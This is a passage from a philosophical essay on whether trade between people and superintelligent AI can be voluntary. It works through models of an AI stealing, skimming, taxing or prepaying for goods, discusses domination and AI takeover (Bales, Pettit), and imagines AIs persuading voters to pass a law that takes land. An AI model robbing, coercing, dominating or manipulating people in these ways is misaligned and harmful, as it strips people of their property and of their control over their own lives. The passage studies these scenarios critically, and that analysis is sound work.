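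In the first case, the AI would rather steal than trade unless it would be punished for stealing, so it buys the zinc if it expects people to enforce the law. It can still get away with small thefts that aren't worth punishing, as shoplifters sometimes do.

In the second case, people can't punish the AI, but they can move their production to a rival's territory. Suppose stealing everything brings the AI 100 this year and 20 a year after people leave, while skimming brings it 60 every year. If δ is what a unit of zinc next year is worth to the AI today, it skims when

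δ × (100 − 20) ≥ 100 − 60

so it skims if δ is at least one half. It never trades, because skimming pays better. Thompson calls this competition between AIs a "market for theft".

In the third case, people are trapped. The same condition applies, but for a different reason. People who lose everything have no reason to produce much the next year, so a patient AI taxes them like a sensible dictator. It might also pay for their health care and schooling if that raised output, and it might do the same for slaves. Thompson points out that an AI designed to care only about the short term, which some safety researchers favor, would be more dangerous here than a patient one.

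In the last case, which he adapts from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa, trade resumes. The AI has one chance to take what it can, so it will steal any surplus that people produce. Knowing this, they produce only enough to live on. The AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist, so it has to pay for it in advance. If buying zinc is worth 80 to the AI and its next-best activity is worth 60, it will pay as long as waiting for delivery reduces the zinc's value to it by no more than a quarter.

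Thompson calls this the bleakest of the four, but when the AI is patient enough, people get the model's payoff for ordinary trade, which is better than being skimmed or taxed. This result may be too optimistic, because the AI in the model cannot take its payment back after people deliver. A superintelligence that could steal zinc could presumably steal money too.

### Is it still voluntary?

Trade in the first case can be as voluntary as any other. The AI's bad motives don't change this, since many shopkeepers also obey the law only because of the police, and buying from them is still voluntary. In the second and third cases, the AI takes people's zinc and gives them nothing for it. That isn't voluntary, even if people can choose which AI takes it.

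The advance payment is harder to judge. Both sides gain from it, and people could refuse and go on living at subsistence, so on a predictive baseline it is an offer. But people are at subsistence only because the AI would rob them if they produced more, so the AI is blocking a situation they would prefer. Zimmerman's two definitions of a coercive offer give different answers here, as they did for the farmer's lost customers. In Thompson's ranking, selling zinc to the AI is better for people than producing freely and being left alone, which is better than subsistence. The AI therefore coerces them if the blocked alternative only has to be better than subsistence, but not if it has to be better than the deal.

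The first definition seemed closer to the truth in the farmer's case, but it is less convincing here because the AI remains ready to rob the people it buys from. Salib and Goldstein say that if people could destroy AIs with impunity, their offers to AIs would "resemble threats much more than bargains". The same is true of offers from AIs that can rob people with impunity, even if the AIs pay well.

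### Depending on goodwill

The political philosopher Philip Pettit would object to the AI's dominance even if it never took anything. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, whether or not that person ever does. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because everything the slave enjoys depends on the master's goodwill.

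*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) applies this idea to AI. It uses "domination" to mean illegitimate power over others, which it distinguishes from taking away people's ability to build good lives and from taking away humanity's influence over the future. People living comfortably under AIs that could ruin them could be dominated and still be able to build good lives. Power over others can be legitimate, as when a basketball coach controls the players' training with their consent and for their benefit.

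Thompson suggests that a superintelligence might limit itself, for example by capping its taxes, so that people would feel safe enough to produce more. That would satisfy Pettit only if someone else could enforce the cap. Bales notes that AIs that respected people might build institutions to restrain those that didn't, but people would then depend on the goodwill of the AIs that respected them.

Barnett could answer that everyone already depends on the goodwill of society at large. Pettit would reply that citizens share control, through courts and elections, of the power that protects them. That reply works as long as courts and elections still respond to people. Pettit's focus on control also explains why he and Nozick could disagree about the same economy, since Nozick asks how the AIs got their wealth and Pettit asks what they could now do with it.

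### Three economies

In the first of three imagined economies, many AI firms compete and the courts work well. In the second, one AI firm has lawfully bought all the water, power and farmland. In the third, AIs persuade 52 percent of voters to pass a law that lets any company buy land at 10 percent above its official value, even if the owner refuses.

| Test | Competing firms | One owner of essentials | New property law |
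|---|---|---|---|
| Threat or offer? | Offers | Depends on the baseline | Depends on whether the law sets the baseline |
| Power to withhold | Small while people have something to sell | Enormous | Owners lose the power to refuse |
| Knowledge | A problem where firms hide facts that matter | The same, with no rival to reveal them | Voters may not know who will gain |
| Persuasion | Varies from sale to sale | Matters less, since people must buy anyway | Depends on the account of manipulation |
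| Understanding | Fine for simple deals | Fine for simple deals | Doubtful if the effects take years |
| Share of the gain | Limited if rivals really compete | As much as the firm wants | At most 10 percent of the official value for the owner |

When firms compete, most simple deals are clearly voluntary, but a contract that only the AI can understand is clearly suspect. Judging the whole economy depends on whose account one uses. Nozick would accept almost any distribution that resulted. Olsaretti would not call a deal voluntary if a person made it because they had no savings and could not do any work that anyone wanted, however many firms were competing. Pettit's judgment would depend on whether people still controlled the courts.

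Philosophers who disagree about the farmer mostly agree about the single owner. Hayek would call this coercion, as in his oasis example. Olsaretti and Pettit would object for their own reasons, and Munger wouldn't call trade with such an owner euvoluntary. Even Nozick has to object if the firm charges whatever it likes. His proviso hardly restricted a company that bought a few farms and a mill, but he says it also limits what someone may accumulate through a series of legitimate purchases, and his example is buying all the world's drinkable water. His theory therefore tests total holdings as well as each deal, although he expected free markets to fail that test very rarely. The remedy is still an open question, since banning water sales would only leave people with less to drink.

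The new property law is the hardest case to judge. Once it passes, a farmer who voted against it and refuses to sell will lose the land anyway, so that sale would not be voluntary. The company would only be using its legal rights. But if Hale was right that bargaining power comes from legal rights, whoever changes the law changes everyone's bargaining power at once.

Whether the voters chose freely depends on how the AIs persuaded them. If the AIs openly gave accurate reasons, they did nothing wrong on the hidden-influence account, but Noggle could still object to what they emphasized and Klenk to how they chose their arguments. Even honest persuasion is a problem here because most of the effect of AI persuasion seems to fade within months, while a law stays in force until somebody repeals it. As with the unequal treaties, a way out would help. The law could lapse after five years unless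 voters renewed it, although a mine might already have been built on the farmer's land by then.
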